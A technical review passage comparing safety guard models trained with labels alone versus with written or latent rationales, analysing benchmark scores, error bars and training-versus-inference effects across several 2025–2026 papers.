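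Results on custom policies give that idea some support. A custom policy is a set of rules in the guard's input that may differ from the rules it learned in training. Sreedhar and colleagues used two collections. DynaGuard covers general safety, prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to take over a chatbot), and bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA describes settings in which ordinary rules may not apply, such as a game that allows slurs or a prosecutor's office that needs graphic descriptions of crimes. Across both collections, the label-only guard averages 84.5 and the reasoning guard 87.8.

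Nearly all of the 3.3-point gain on custom policies comes from CoSA, where the score rises from 81.8 to 88.2. The largest improvement is in the game setting, from 72.0 to 86.5. The reported DynaGuard averages are 87.1 for the label-only guard and 87.6 for the guard trained with rationales, but the label-only guard's four DynaGuard scores average 88.5. Correcting this puts the label-only guard slightly ahead on DynaGuard and reduces the overall gain on custom policies to about 2.8 points.

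The reasoning guard's CoSA score is also noisy, with a standard deviation of 2 points when the guard generates new rationales for the same inputs. A 6.4-point gain is still well above that variation.

WildGuard can't follow a custom policy because its input has no place for one. Sreedhar and colleagues still take its score of 68.8 on custom policies as a sign that guards without reasoning handle new policies badly. Their own label-only guard scores almost 16 points higher, also without writing a rationale. The two guards have different base models, but much of the gap must come from the fact that the label-only guard receives the policy as input.

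The experiment with Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from Google, shows nearly the opposite pattern. Rationales raise the standard average by 2.3 points, from 80.7 to 83.0. OpenAI Moderation again improves most, from 65.7 to 75.8, and accounts for about half of the gain. ToxicChat improves by 5.5 points. On custom policies, however, the average barely changes, from 83.1 to 83.4. CoSA rises by 1.9 points, but DynaGuard falls by 1.4, largely because the score for the ban on tax advice drops from 87.4 to 74.5.

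Sreedhar and colleagues write that reasoning helped Gemma "particularly on custom policy benchmarks", but its scores rose much more on the standard tests. The claim that reasoning mainly helps with unfamiliar policies therefore depends on one model's results on CoSA.

They also trained a reasoning guard on AEGIS 2.0 instead of WildGuardMix. It averages 84.6 on the standard tests, 0.9 points above the released AEGIS 2.0 guard. The lead is the same as before, but they didn't train their own label-only guard on this data, so differences in training procedure could explain it.

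### No gain at 1B

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* reports the most tightly controlled comparison of target outputs. Both guards are trained on the same data from the public GuardReasoner corpus, with the same optimizer and schedule, and differ only in whether the target includes the rationale. Each result is an average over three seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. The two 1B guards differ by 0.07 points, and the paper concludes that the rationale doesn't improve accuracy.

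Both guards made only one pass over the data, and they appear to have trained through low-rank adapters. This technique, known as LoRA, freezes each chosen matrix of the base model, $W_0$, and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and $B$ and $A$ have an inner dimension of 16, training adjusts about 65,500 numbers instead of 4.2 million. Learning to write a good rationale plausibly takes more training than learning to output three labels, so a short run with adapters could favour the label-only guard.

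The scores give only limited support to this objection. The reasoning guard's 81.35 is slightly above the 81.01 that Liu and colleagues reached with three passes and full training of every parameter, so it can't have been badly undertrained. But the paper's other fine-tuning run, apparently with rationales and different settings, scored 81.93, which would put reasoning half a point ahead of the label-only guard. The paper doesn't report a label-only score with those settings, and that score might well be higher too.

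T5-base scores seven points lower when trained with rationales, but this is weak evidence about guard models in general. T5-base is an older model with 220 million parameters, and the paper attributes the loss to exposure bias. In training, the model predicts each token of a rationale from the teacher's preceding text. At inference it has to continue from its own text, so an early mistake can corrupt the rest of the rationale and the verdict. This is less likely with a label-only output, which is only a few tokens long. Larger models write more reliable rationales, so the loss probably shrinks with size, and the paper treats the T5 result as secondary.

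The paper also concludes that rationales bring no measurable gain "on a fixed base, at both 1.24B and 3B", but it has no matched pair at 3B. Its claim at that size relies on the released GuardReasoner 3B scoring slightly below the paper's own encoder, which has a different architecture and pretraining. This comparison doesn't show what Llama 3.2 3B would score after training on the same labels without rationales. The paper has no 8B pair either, so it doesn't contradict the small gain Sreedhar and colleagues found at that size.

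### Error bars for a one-point gap

A 15-point gap needs no statistics, but a gap of one point does. Suppose that training the same guard again changes its score with a standard deviation of $s$, and that each reported score is an average over $n$ training runs. The standard error of the difference between two guards is then

$$s\sqrt{2/n}.$$

For the 1B pair in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, $s$ is at most 0.4 and $n$ is 3, which gives a standard error of up to 0.33. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9 points either side of the measured difference, from roughly −1.0 to +0.8. The experiment therefore rules out a gain close to the 6.30 points in GuardReasoner's ablation, but not a gain of half a point.

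Sreedhar and colleagues report that their reasoning guard's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points between generations. Scores varied more with the training data, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across reasoning guards trained on four different random subsets of 5,000 examples.

If that figure also applies to the main comparison, which used one training run per guard, the difference between two guards has a standard error of 0.71 points. Two equally good guards would then differ by 0.9 points or more about one time in five. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce Gemma's 2.3-point gain, unless that model's performance varies much more from one training run to the next.

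Five training runs per guard would reduce the 95% margin to about 0.7 points at the same level of noise, small enough to make a one-point gap credible despite variation between training runs. But more runs wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test sets. In Sreedhar and colleagues' results for Llama, the difference between the two guards varies so much across the nine test sets that its average has a standard error of 1.2 points. The label-only guard could easily have scored higher on another reasonable selection of test sets.

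Small test sets also add noise. XSTest has 446 responses to judge for harm. Suppose 80 are harmful. A guard that catches 70 of them and raises 9 false alarms has an F1 of 88.1, while one that catches 75 and raises 6 false alarms has an F1 of 93.2. Eight changed verdicts can therefore produce a gap of 5.1 points, close to the 5.9 that Sreedhar and colleagues report for this set.

The usual remedy is a paired bootstrap, which draws thousands of random samples from the test items, with replacement, scores both guards on each sample, and counts how often their ranking reverses. None of the three papers reports such a test for its same-base comparison. A paired bootstrap, several seeds and a separately tuned learning rate for each guard would together show whether a gain of about one point is real.

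### Explanations placed after the verdict

In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar ablation on a model that was already a guard. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B on 15,000 examples from BeaverTails, once with labels alone and once with labels and critiques explaining why a conversation is safe or unsafe. GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote the critiques from the known labels. ThinkGuard, the version trained with critiques, gives its verdict before its explanation.

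| Test set | Label-only | ThinkGuard |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.7 | 82.3 |
| ToxicChat | 56.0 | 63.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| Average, as reported | 72.3 | 74.8 |

These scores count an unsafe verdict as correct only if the guard also names the right category of harm, so they aren't comparable with the F1 scores in the other papers. The label-only guard is better on BeaverTails, the source of the training data, and ThinkGuard is better on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. Training on critiques may have kept ThinkGuard from overfitting to BeaverTails. ThinkGuard gives its verdict before its explanation, so its gains on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix must come from training on critiques, not from reasoning at inference.

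Wen and colleagues also trained a guard that explains first and decides afterwards, as GuardReasoner does. They report its results on BeaverTails only:

| Guard, trained on 15,000 examples | Accuracy | F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 79.1 | 83.7 | 75.4 |
| Verdict, then explanation (ThinkGuard) | 81.2 | 82.3 | 76.4 |
| Explanation, then verdict | 78.1 | 81.7 | 69.3 |

Macro F1 averages the scores for the separate harm categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The guard that reasons before its verdict does worst on all three measures, and its macro F1 is six points below the label-only guard's. This is the paper's closest equivalent to a standard same-base comparison, and it favors the label-only guard.

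This test is narrow, though, because it uses only BeaverTails, where ThinkGuard also trails the label-only guard on F1. The explanation-first guard might have done better on ToxicChat or WildGuardMix, as ThinkGuard did. The ranking of the two guards that explain also reverses with 9,000 training examples, where the explanation-first guard has an F1 of 71.0 against ThinkGuard's 69.9. Wen and colleagues report no repeated runs, so differences of one or two points in these tables may be noise.

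### Whether rationales save training data

Rationales that hardly raise a guard's final score could still be worthwhile if they let it reach that score with fewer labelled examples. Sreedhar and colleagues claim in their abstract that reasoning guards perform competitively with "significantly fewer training examples than their non-reasoning counterparts".

A reasoning guard trained on 5,000 random examples from WildGuardMix averages 84.2 on the standard tests, against 84.1 for the reasoning guard trained on the full training set. The average over four random subsets of this size is 84.0, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of examples. Scores fall to 82.8 with 2,500 examples, 78.0 with 1,000 and 74.6 with 500.

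Sreedhar and colleagues compare the small reasoning guard, trained on 5,000 examples, with a label-only guard that was trained on the full set and scored 83.2. They don't include a label-only guard trained on the same 5,000 examples. If the label-only guard also levels off at 5,000 examples, it needs no more data than the reasoning guard does. The experiment therefore shows that most of WildGuardMix is redundant for a guard trained with rationales, but it can't show that the rationales are the reason.

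The decline at small sizes is also hard to interpret. Each guard in that series made the same number of passes over its data, so a guard with a tenth of the examples got a tenth of the training steps. In another experiment, Sreedhar and colleagues trained a reasoning guard for 50 passes over 500 examples, and it reached 82.8. This is 8.2 points above the original series' average for 500 examples and only 1.2 points below its average for 5,000 examples, where five passes give the same number of steps. Much of the decline was therefore due to less training rather than less data, and a label-only guard could benefit from extra passes too.

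The case for data efficiency is somewhat stronger on custom policies. The guard trained on 500 examples for 50 passes scores 86.4, while the label-only guard trained on the full set scores 84.5. But the small training set might itself help, because long training on one set of rules could weaken the base model's ability to follow another. A label-only guard trained on 500 examples might also keep more of that ability.

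Wen and colleagues trained matched guards with and without explanations on 3,000 to 15,000 examples and tested them on BeaverTails. If explanations made training more data-efficient, ThinkGuard, the guard trained with them, should have its largest advantage with the least data. Wen and colleagues report that its lead was slight at 3,000 and 6,000 examples and widened beyond 9,000. At 15,000, the label-only guard was ahead on F1 and behind on macro F1. ThinkGuard gives its verdict before its explanation, so this doesn't directly test guards that reason first, but the results don't support the claim of greater data efficiency.

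Label-only guards can also learn from a fraction of their data. The encoder in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* loses about 1.5 points when it trains on a quarter of the GuardReasoner corpus, about 32,000 examples. Sreedhar and colleagues' reasoning guard loses less with far fewer examples, but the encoder is a much smaller model with a different training set, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rationales.

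Counting examples also understates how much text the reasoning guard trains on. Sreedhar and colleagues' full rationales average about 300 tokens, so 5,000 of them contain about 1.5 million tokens. The label-only outputs for all 86,759 examples in WildGuardTrain, at roughly 17 tokens each, add up to about the same amount. A developer who has few human labels and cheap access to a strong teacher might still prefer the rationales, provided that a label-only guard needs the other 80,000 examples.

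## Rationales used in training but not written at inference

In a same-base comparison, the reasoning guard differs from the other guard in two ways, and either could raise its score. It was trained on the teacher's explanations, and it writes its own reasoning before each verdict, which gives it more computation per item and lets the verdict build on intermediate conclusions. ThinkGuard's results suggest that training on explanations can help even without reasoning before the verdict, since ThinkGuard gives its verdict first and explains it afterward.

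A two-by-two design separates the two effects. Each cell holds the F1 of one kind of guard, all built on the same base model and the same examples:

| | Verdict only at inference | Rationale, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels only | $F_{00}$ | $F_{01}$ |
| Trained with rationales | $F_{10}$ | $F_{11}$ |

The total gain then splits into a training effect and a writing effect:

$$F_{11} - F_{00} = \underbrace{(F_{10} - F_{00})}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{(F_{11} - F_{10})}_{\text{writing}}.$$

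An ordinary comparison of guards with the same base model measures only the combined effect of training on rationales and writing them at inference. Separating the two effects matters to anyone who runs a guard, because only writing the rationales adds tokens at inference, a few hundred per item.

The cell $F_{01}$ usually stays empty because a guard trained only on labels tends to answer with a label immediately, even when instructed to think first. The split doesn't need that cell, but without it nobody can tell whether writing a rationale at inference would help a guard that had never seen one in training.

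### Nvidia's dual-mode guard

Measuring $F_{10}$ takes a guard that has learned from rationales and can still answer directly. Sreedhar and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, built one by splitting their training set at random. Half of the examples kept their rationales and the other half had only labels. A marker at the start of each prompt told the guard which format to produce, and the same marker switches reasoning on or off at inference. They trained this dual-mode guard on both of their base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B:

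| Training targets | At inference | Llama, standard tests | Llama, custom policies | Gemma, standard tests | Gemma, custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | verdict only | 83.2 | 84.5 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| Half labels, half rationales | verdict only | 84.7 | 85.5 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| Half labels, half rationales | rationale first | 84.6 | 86.8 | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| Rationales | rationale first | 84.1 | 87.8 | 83.0 | 83.4 |

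The top row is $F_{00}$ and the second row is $F_{10}$. The last two rows are two versions of $F_{11}$, one from a guard that learned both formats and one from a guard that learned only to reason.

For Llama on the standard tests, the training effect is 1.5 points and the writing effect is −0.1, so the guard keeps the whole benefit of the rationales when it writes none. Results on individual test sets support this. With reasoning off, the dual-mode guard beats the label-only guard by 7.2 points on OpenAI Moderation and 4.6 points on XSTest, the two sets that account for the average gain of the guard trained only to reason.

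Writing the rationale at inference does change some scores. It raises the dual-mode guard's F1 by 2.3 points on the responses in JailbreakBench and by 1.8 on those in XSTest, but lowers it from 81.2 to 75.7 on those in AEGIS 2.0. The guard trained only to reason also loses points on the AEGIS 2.0 responses, so the loss seems to come from writing the rationale, not from the training.

The estimate of the writing effect is more reliable than that of the training effect because both of its scores come from a single trained model, and the dual-mode guard's overall score varies by only about 0.2 points between generations. The training effect compares two separately trained models. With the run-to-run variation assumed in the previous section, the standard error of such a difference is 0.71 points, so a gain of 1.5 points is probably real.

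Its cause is also unknown. The dual-mode guard was trained on half as many bare labels as the label-only guard over the same five passes, and if the label-only guard had begun to overfit, training on fewer labels could have helped by itself. Training a label-only guard on half of the set would test this. The design also can't separate the effect of learning to reason from the effect of learning facts about harm from the teacher's explanations.

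Writing rationales at inference still helps Llama on custom policies. Training with rationales raises its score by 1.0 point, and writing them adds another 1.3. All of the gain from writing comes from CoSA, the collection whose settings relax or reverse ordinary rules. The dual-mode guard's CoSA average rises from 83.2 to 86.5 when it reasons, with the largest improvements in the game that allows slurs (76.5 to 86.7) and the prosecutor's office (72.0 to 80.0). On the DynaGuard policies, writing rationales lowers the average from 87.7 to 87.0. The true loss may be larger, because the four DynaGuard scores with reasoning off average 88.9, not the reported 87.7. Correcting that average reduces the overall gain from writing on custom policies to about 0.8 points.

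The same contrast is sharper for Gemma. Writing the rationale raises its CoSA average by 4.5 points and lowers its DynaGuard average by 3.6 points, largely because the score for the ban on tax advice falls from 87.4 to 72.9. A plausible reading is that a written rationale helps a guard apply a rule that contradicts its training, but makes little difference or does some harm when the rule resembles what the guard already learned. Sreedhar and colleagues similarly recommend turning reasoning off while the rules stay fixed and on when they change.

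But Gemma's results differ from Llama's on the standard tests. Gemma's training effect is 0.9 points and its writing effect is 1.4, so more than half of its gain depends on the written rationale. Perhaps a 4B model can't learn as much from training on rationales and needs to write one each time. With one training run per model, the difference could also be chance.

### DT-Guard and the cost of an unfamiliar format

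*DT-Guard*, from the Chinese company Ant Group, is designed entirely around reasoning in training and answering directly afterwards. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this on one 4-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-4B, and found that rationales can easily do more harm than good.

The training set began as 1.9 million examples from public safety datasets. The teacher, GLM-5.1, wrote a rationale for each example, then gave three labels in a fixed order: the user's intent (normal, risky or attack), the category of risk, and the safety verdict. Examples stayed in the set if the teacher's verdict matched the dataset's own label. Otherwise, the teacher ran three more times. If all three runs agreed on a new label, human experts decided whether to accept it, and if the runs disagreed, the example was labeled "borderline". Filtering and balancing left 811,897 examples,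 of which 44,763 were borderline.

Liu, Miao and colleagues then trained five versions of the first stage, v0 to v4, and added two further stages to the last one. They scored every version with reasoning off, on ten sets of prompts and seven sets of responses:

| Version | Training targets | Prompts | Responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | category and verdict | 85.5 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| v1 | the same, plus intent | 86.3 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
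| v2 | as v1, with a rationale for every example | 83.1 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| v3 | as v1, with a rationale for half of the examples | 84.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| v4 | as v3, but with a rationale for every borderline example | 85.9 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Stage 2 | v4, then fine-tuning on examples it always got wrong | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| Stage 3 | stage 2, then DPO on examples it sometimes got wrong | 88.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 |

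In the two-by-two design, v1 is $F_{00}$, and v2, v3 and v4 are three versions of $F_{10}$. The training effect is −2.8 points when every example has a rationale, −1.6 when half of them do, and +0.4 with the selective recipe.

v4's lead of 0.4 points over v1 is too small to count as evidence of a benefit. The only planned difference between v3 and v4 is that the other half of the borderline examples also received rationales. This affects about 22,000 examples, under 3% of the corpus, yet the average rises by 2.0 points. ToxicChat gains 8.5 points, while Sorry-Bench, another set of harmful prompts, loses 7.0. Either adding rationales to these borderline examples has a very large effect or scores vary a great deal between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs. If scores do vary that much, v4's lead over v1 could be chance.

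The finished guard scores 87.8, which is 2.7 points above v0. Stages 2 and 3, which concentrate on hard examples, contribute 1.8 of those points. Both stages use outputs with rationales, and no control runs them with bare labels, so a label-only guard might gain as much from the same extra training. Liu, Miao and colleagues nevertheless take the 2.7-point gain as proof that a guard can internalise reasoning.

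The drop from v1 to v2 is more informative. Liu, Miao and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the training and inference formats. In training, v2 always produced a rationale before its labels, so it learned $P_\theta(r \mid x)$ and $P_\theta(y \mid x, r)$. With reasoning off, it has to produce the labels directly after the input, which requires $P_\theta(y \mid x)$. It did not learn this distribution in fine-tuning, because a rationale always followed the input.

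This mismatch biases any test that simply switches reasoning on and off in one model. Let $F_{\text{on}}$ and $F_{\text{off}}$ be that model's scores in its two modes, and let $F_{00}$ again be the score of the same base model trained on labels alone. Then

$$F_{\text{on}} - F_{\text{off}} = (F_{\text{on}} - F_{00}) + (F_{00} - F_{\text{off}}).$$

The term $F_{\text{on}} - F_{00}$ is the reasoning guard's advantage over one trained only on labels, which is what a developer choosing between the two wants to know. The term $F_{00} - F_{\text{off}}$ includes the penalty for the unfamiliar format. For v2, this second term is 85.6 − 82.8, or 2.8 points. If v2 scored 85.6 with reasoning on, the same as v1, an on/off test would show a 2.8-point gain from reasoning, although training on labels alone would have given the same accuracy with far fewer tokens.

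An on/off test can also understate the benefit of rationales. Llama's dual-mode guard beats the label-only guard by about 1.5 points in both modes, but its on/off difference is −0.1 points because the benefit of training with rationales is present in both modes and cancels out. An on/off test therefore needs a separately trained label-only guard for comparison.

A simple check for the mismatch is whether each mode does at least as well as a guard trained for that mode alone. On the standard tests, Nvidia's dual-mode guards pass with both base models. DT-Guard's v3, which also mixed the two formats half and half, fails by 1.6 points. Nvidia's marker, which signals which format is coming, may explain some of the difference. Liu, Miao and colleagues mention no equivalent. They also had about nine times as much labelled data, so a label-only guard had less to gain from a teacher's explanations.

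### Latent reasoning in CoLaGuard

A guard that doesn't write its rationale at inference also loses the extra computation that writing it involves. Latent reasoning keeps some of that computation without writing the rationale. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) applies it to a guard called CoLaGuard.

When a language model writes, its last layer produces a hidden state $h_{t-1}$, a list of a few thousand numbers. The model converts this into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token $v$, and takes that token's embedding $e(v)$, another list of numbers, as its next input. Picking a single token discards most of what the hidden state contained. In a latent step, the model picks no token and forms the next input from the hidden state itself.

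The difficulty is that a pretrained model expects embeddings of words, and a raw hidden state doesn't look like one. CoLaGuard therefore mixes the two:

$$\tilde e_t = \alpha\, h_{t-1} + (1 - \alpha) \sum_{v} p(v \mid h_{t-1})\, e(v).$$

The sum is an average over the most probable next tokens. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.6 early in this part of the training. In the 8B version, a small adapter network then maps the mixture into the model's input space. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, the method reduces to an earlier method, Coconut, which feeds back only the hidden state.

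A model can't do anything useful with latent steps until it has practised with them, so Sai and colleagues replaced the written rationale gradually:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GuardReasoner's rationales for three passes, leaving out the refusal task. The result is an ordinary reasoning guard.
2. They removed the first step of every rationale and put one latent step in its place. The guard trained for one pass to write the remaining steps and the labels.
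3. They repeated this, removing one more written step in each pass, until the guard had six latent steps. About 80% of the rationales have no more than six steps.
4. In a final pass they removed whatever text was left, so the guard went from six latent steps straight to the labels.

After two replacements in the rationale for the tiger exchange, two latent steps take the place of the sentences noting that the user wants an exotic animal and that buying one can be legal. The guard still has to write that the request is harmless and that the assistant recommends theft. The loss covers only this remaining text and the labels, so the latent steps have no target of their own. They become useful only if carrying information about the deleted sentences helps the guard predict the later text.

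After training, CoLaGuard averages 83.78 over five prompt sets and five response sets, with each set weighted equally within its task, and GuardReasoner 8B averages 83.77. Six latent steps can therefore replace a written rationale of a few hundred tokens without lowering the average score on these tests, although CoLaGuard made ten passes over the data in total and GuardReasoner made three before its DPO stage.

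Whether the latent steps contribute anything is a separate question. Sai and colleagues address it by taking the finished guard and cutting its latent steps short:

| Latent steps at inference | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 80.92 | 82.31 | 82.43 | 83.78 |

They conclude that each step contributes to the decision, and that the 80.92 with no steps shows how much training on rationales achieves alone. The first conclusion holds for this guard, which clearly depends on the steps. But we can't use the 80.92 to estimate how well a label-only guard would do, because this guard has the same mismatch between training and inference as DT-Guard's v2. In its last stage of training, it always had six latent steps before the labels, so it could leave part of the computation to them, and cutting the steps removes that part. A guard trained without latent steps would have learned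 to finish the computation while reading the input.

The scores fit this explanation. Going from two steps to four adds only 0.12 points, while going from four to six, the number used in training, adds 1.35. Sai and colleagues also report results for a real label-only guard, WildGuard 7B, which averages 82.5 on the same ten test sets. That is 1.6 points above CoLaGuard truncated to no latent steps and 1.3 below the full version. WildGuard has a different base model and less training data, so it isn't a matched control either, but its score suggests that 2.86 points is too high an estimate of what latent steps add to a well-trained guard.

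Another control keeps six latent steps but uses plain Coconut, and it scores 81.82. This isolates the effect of the mixing formula, which adds 1.96 points. The control also scores below WildGuard, so six extra steps don't guarantee a good result.

### Latent guards with retrained controls

*RealGuard* describes a similar guard with much better controls. Training starts from the released GuardReasoner and replaces the rationales for prompt harm, refusal and response harm one task at a time, with one latent step for each. At inference the guard decides for itself when to stop, after at most six steps, and the 8B version averages only 1.6. For comparison, the paper trains three other guards from the same starting point with matched settings:

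| Further training from GuardReasoner | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
| Written rationales | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
| Latent steps from the start, no rationale text | 82.18 | 84.03 | 83.97 |
| Latent steps that gradually replace the rationales (RealGuard) | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |

These are all averages over the three tasks. Each guard trains in the same format it uses at inference, so the mismatch does not affect any of them.

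The paper emphasises RealGuard's lead over the label-only version, which is 1.19, 1.43 and 2.07 points at the three sizes. That lead combines the effect of the latent steps with the effect of continuing to train on rationale text while the steps gradually replace it. The version with latent steps from the start also learns from labels alone, so it differs from the label-only version only in the extra computation before the verdict. It leads the label-only version by 0.68, 1.05 and 1.02 points. The gradual replacement accounts for the other 0.51, 0.38 and 1.05 points.

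At 3B and 8B, most of the gain from the latent steps is in refusal detection, where they add more than two points. On prompt harm, the label-only version scores slightly higher at both sizes. Each result comes from a single run, but RealGuard's average varies by no more than 0.2 points across three seeds. If the other versions are equally stable, a one-point gain is much larger than the variation between seeds.

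The same table gives an estimate of the writing effect. The label-only version started as GuardReasoner, so it has already learned from rationales and belongs in cell $F_{10}$. The version that continues with written rationales belongs in $F_{11}$. Writing adds 0.54 points at 1B, subtracts 0.20 at 3B and adds 0.66 at 8B, an average gain of a third of a point. This agrees with Nvidia's result for Llama that writing adds little on standard tests.

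These controls also can't measure the training effect, because no version began from the plain Llama model and so the table has no $F_{00}$. The table does add to the evidence that GuardReasoner's own label-only baseline was too weak. The label-only version here scores about 15 points higher at 8B, a larger gap than prior training on rationales is likely to explain.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, which reads 32 learned latent tokens after the prompt in a single pass. The paper includes no version without the tokens. Swapping the latent states between examples generally lowers the guard's confidence in the correct label when the states come from an example with the opposite label. The states therefore influence the verdict, but this doesn't show that they make it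 more accurate than a label-only guard's.

Islam et al. and Sreedhar et al. both trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on WildGuardMix, so their guards can be roughly compared. On WildGuardTest's prompts, Islam et al.'s LR-Guard scores 88.9 and the label-only guard from Sreedhar et al. at Nvidia scores 88.5. On the prompts of AEGIS 2.0 and ToxicChat, the label-only guard leads by about two points, perhaps partly because its input lists the harm categories.

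Latent steps give their largest gain on custom policies. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) built a guard on Qwen3-4B that takes four latent steps to work out the user's intent and six to find the relevant rules, then gives a verdict and lists the numbers of the violated rules. They tested it on a modified version of DynaBench, a different collection from the DynaGuard policies above. Examples have 13.8 rules on average. They shuffled the rules in half of the examples. They also deleted the violated rule from some of the unsafe examples, which changed the correct verdict to "safe".

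The guard answers 72.19% of items correctly with ten latent steps. A version trained on the same data without latent steps reaches 68.14%, and one that writes out its reasoning reaches 73.11%. The extra computation therefore adds about four points, and writing out the reasoning adds just under one more. The version without latent steps is a fairer control than a trained guard whose latent steps are cut short, because it learned to answer directly.

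The four-point gain still isn't due to computation alone. Li, Zhao and Xiao also train the latent steps to match the teacher's hidden states and to support a summary of its reasoning, and a guard with no latent steps can't receive all of that supervision. The test set is also small. It appears to have 543 items, judging by the percentages, which would make the gain 22 verdicts. That difference would be statistically significant only if the two guards disagreed on fewer than about 125 items.

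## Turning reasoning on and off in one trained model

The most direct way to test the effect of a written rationale is to run one trained guard twice on the same items, once with a rationale and once without. NVIDIA's guide *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* explains how to do this with a released version of its dual-mode guard, built on Gemma 3 4B. One setting switches the rationale on or off, and the rest of the prompt stays the same.

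Both runs use the same weights, so a difference between them can't come from model size, training data or the teacher. But the run with a rationale generates many more tokens, and the model may have had less training on one of the two output formats, as DT-Guard's v2 did. One mode may also be stricter, flagging more items at the usual threshold of 0.5 without being any better at telling harmful from harmless.

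The software around the guard can also create a difference between the two modes. NVIDIA's sample configuration limits the output to 400 tokens in both. Two lines of labels never reach that limit, but a long rationale can reach it before the guard gives its verdict. The guide's example of a custom output parser treats any answer it can't read as safe, so a harmful item would get through if the rationale used up the limit.

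### AdaGuard and DynaGuard in both modes

*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model from the bank Capital One that reads an input and a list of policies, then judges whether the input violates each one. It has three modes: reasoning off, reasoning on, and a mode in which it decides for each policy whether to write a rationale. Every fine-tuning example appears in all three formats, so the guard has been trained to answer directly. The paper also tests DynaGuard 8B, another guard that accepts custom policies, with and without a rationale.

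| Test set | AdaGuard, off | AdaGuard, on | AdaGuard, chooses | DynaGuard, off | DynaGuard, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 84.6 | 78.9 | 80.5 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 84.6 | 86.3 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| Sorry-Bench | 92.9 | 89.6 | 95.8 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| XSTest | 87.3 | 91.7 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 89.6 |
| Average of these five | 89.8 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |
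| Unseen policies | 86.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 79.6 | 79.4 |

This AdaGuard is built on Google's Gemma 4 E4B. The scores average the F1 for violations and the F1 for compliant inputs, so they aren't comparable with the F1 scores in earlier sections.

Writing a rationale for every policy raises AdaGuard's average score on the five standard sets by 0.2 points and DynaGuard's by 0.8. AdaGuard's small average gain includes a 4.4-point rise on XSTest and a 3.3-point fall on Sorry-Bench.

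On unseen policies, AdaGuard gains 1.6 points and DynaGuard loses 0.2. That test set has 12,291 inputs, so AdaGuard's gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of items. However, the unseen policies are new rules about familiar subjects, such as fraud, hate speech and self-harm. Kazemi Rad and colleagues sorted the harm categories into 20 broad families and held out one category from each, leaving related categories in the training data.

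AdaGuard scores highest on the standard sets when it decides whether to reason, but this mode isn't a simple mix of the two fixed modes. It always starts by analyzing the input, even if it then skips the rationale for every policy. It also scores lower than both fixed modes on WildGuardTest and higher than both on Sorry-Bench, so some of its 0.8-point lead over constant reasoning could be chance.

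Kazemi Rad and colleagues don't report results for a version of AdaGuard trained only on labels, so these figures don't show whether training it on rationales was worthwhile.

### Easy and hard items

A rationale should matter most where a quick judgement is unreliable. To find such cases, Kazemi Rad and colleagues had three models (Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss) each judge every input-policy pair 32 times. They labelled a pair hard if at least one model's most common verdict made up less than 85% of its 32 verdicts, as in a 27 to 5 split.

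Turning reasoning on raised F1 on hard pairs by 7 to 9 points, both in the original Gemma model and in the guard fine-tuned from it, before the reinforcement learning that produced the final AdaGuard. The gain was about the same before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning didn't make reasoning more useful for Gemma. On easy pairs reasoning made little difference, and all scores were between 85 and 90. In a second guard, built on Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 4B and tested after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, reasoning raised F1 on hard pairs by 23.1 points, from a very low 21.8 to 44.9.

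This is some of the best evidence that a written rationale can improve a verdict, but the way the test set was made probably exaggerates the gain. Gemma 4 31B produced the reference verdicts, writing a rationale before each one, and a second model checked its work. In a sample of 82 rationales, a human annotator agreed with the second model's judgement of the final verdict 93% of the time. Hard pairs are defined as those on which models give unstable answers, so their reference verdicts are also the least certain. A smaller Gemma model that reasons in a similar way may match those verdicts more often without being more accurate.

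Hard pairs are also overrepresented, because Kazemi Rad and colleagues pruned a collection in which most pairs were easy. Hard pairs make up 31% of the policies attached to an average test input. In traffic with few hard pairs, an 8-point gain on them would barely change the overall score.

### Verdicts fixed and verdicts broken

A tiny difference between two averages doesn't mean that the rationale has no effect on individual items. Take 1,000 invented items that a guard judges in both modes:

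| | Correct without a rationale | Wrong without a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with a rationale | 820 | 62 |
| Wrong with a rationale | 58 | 60 |

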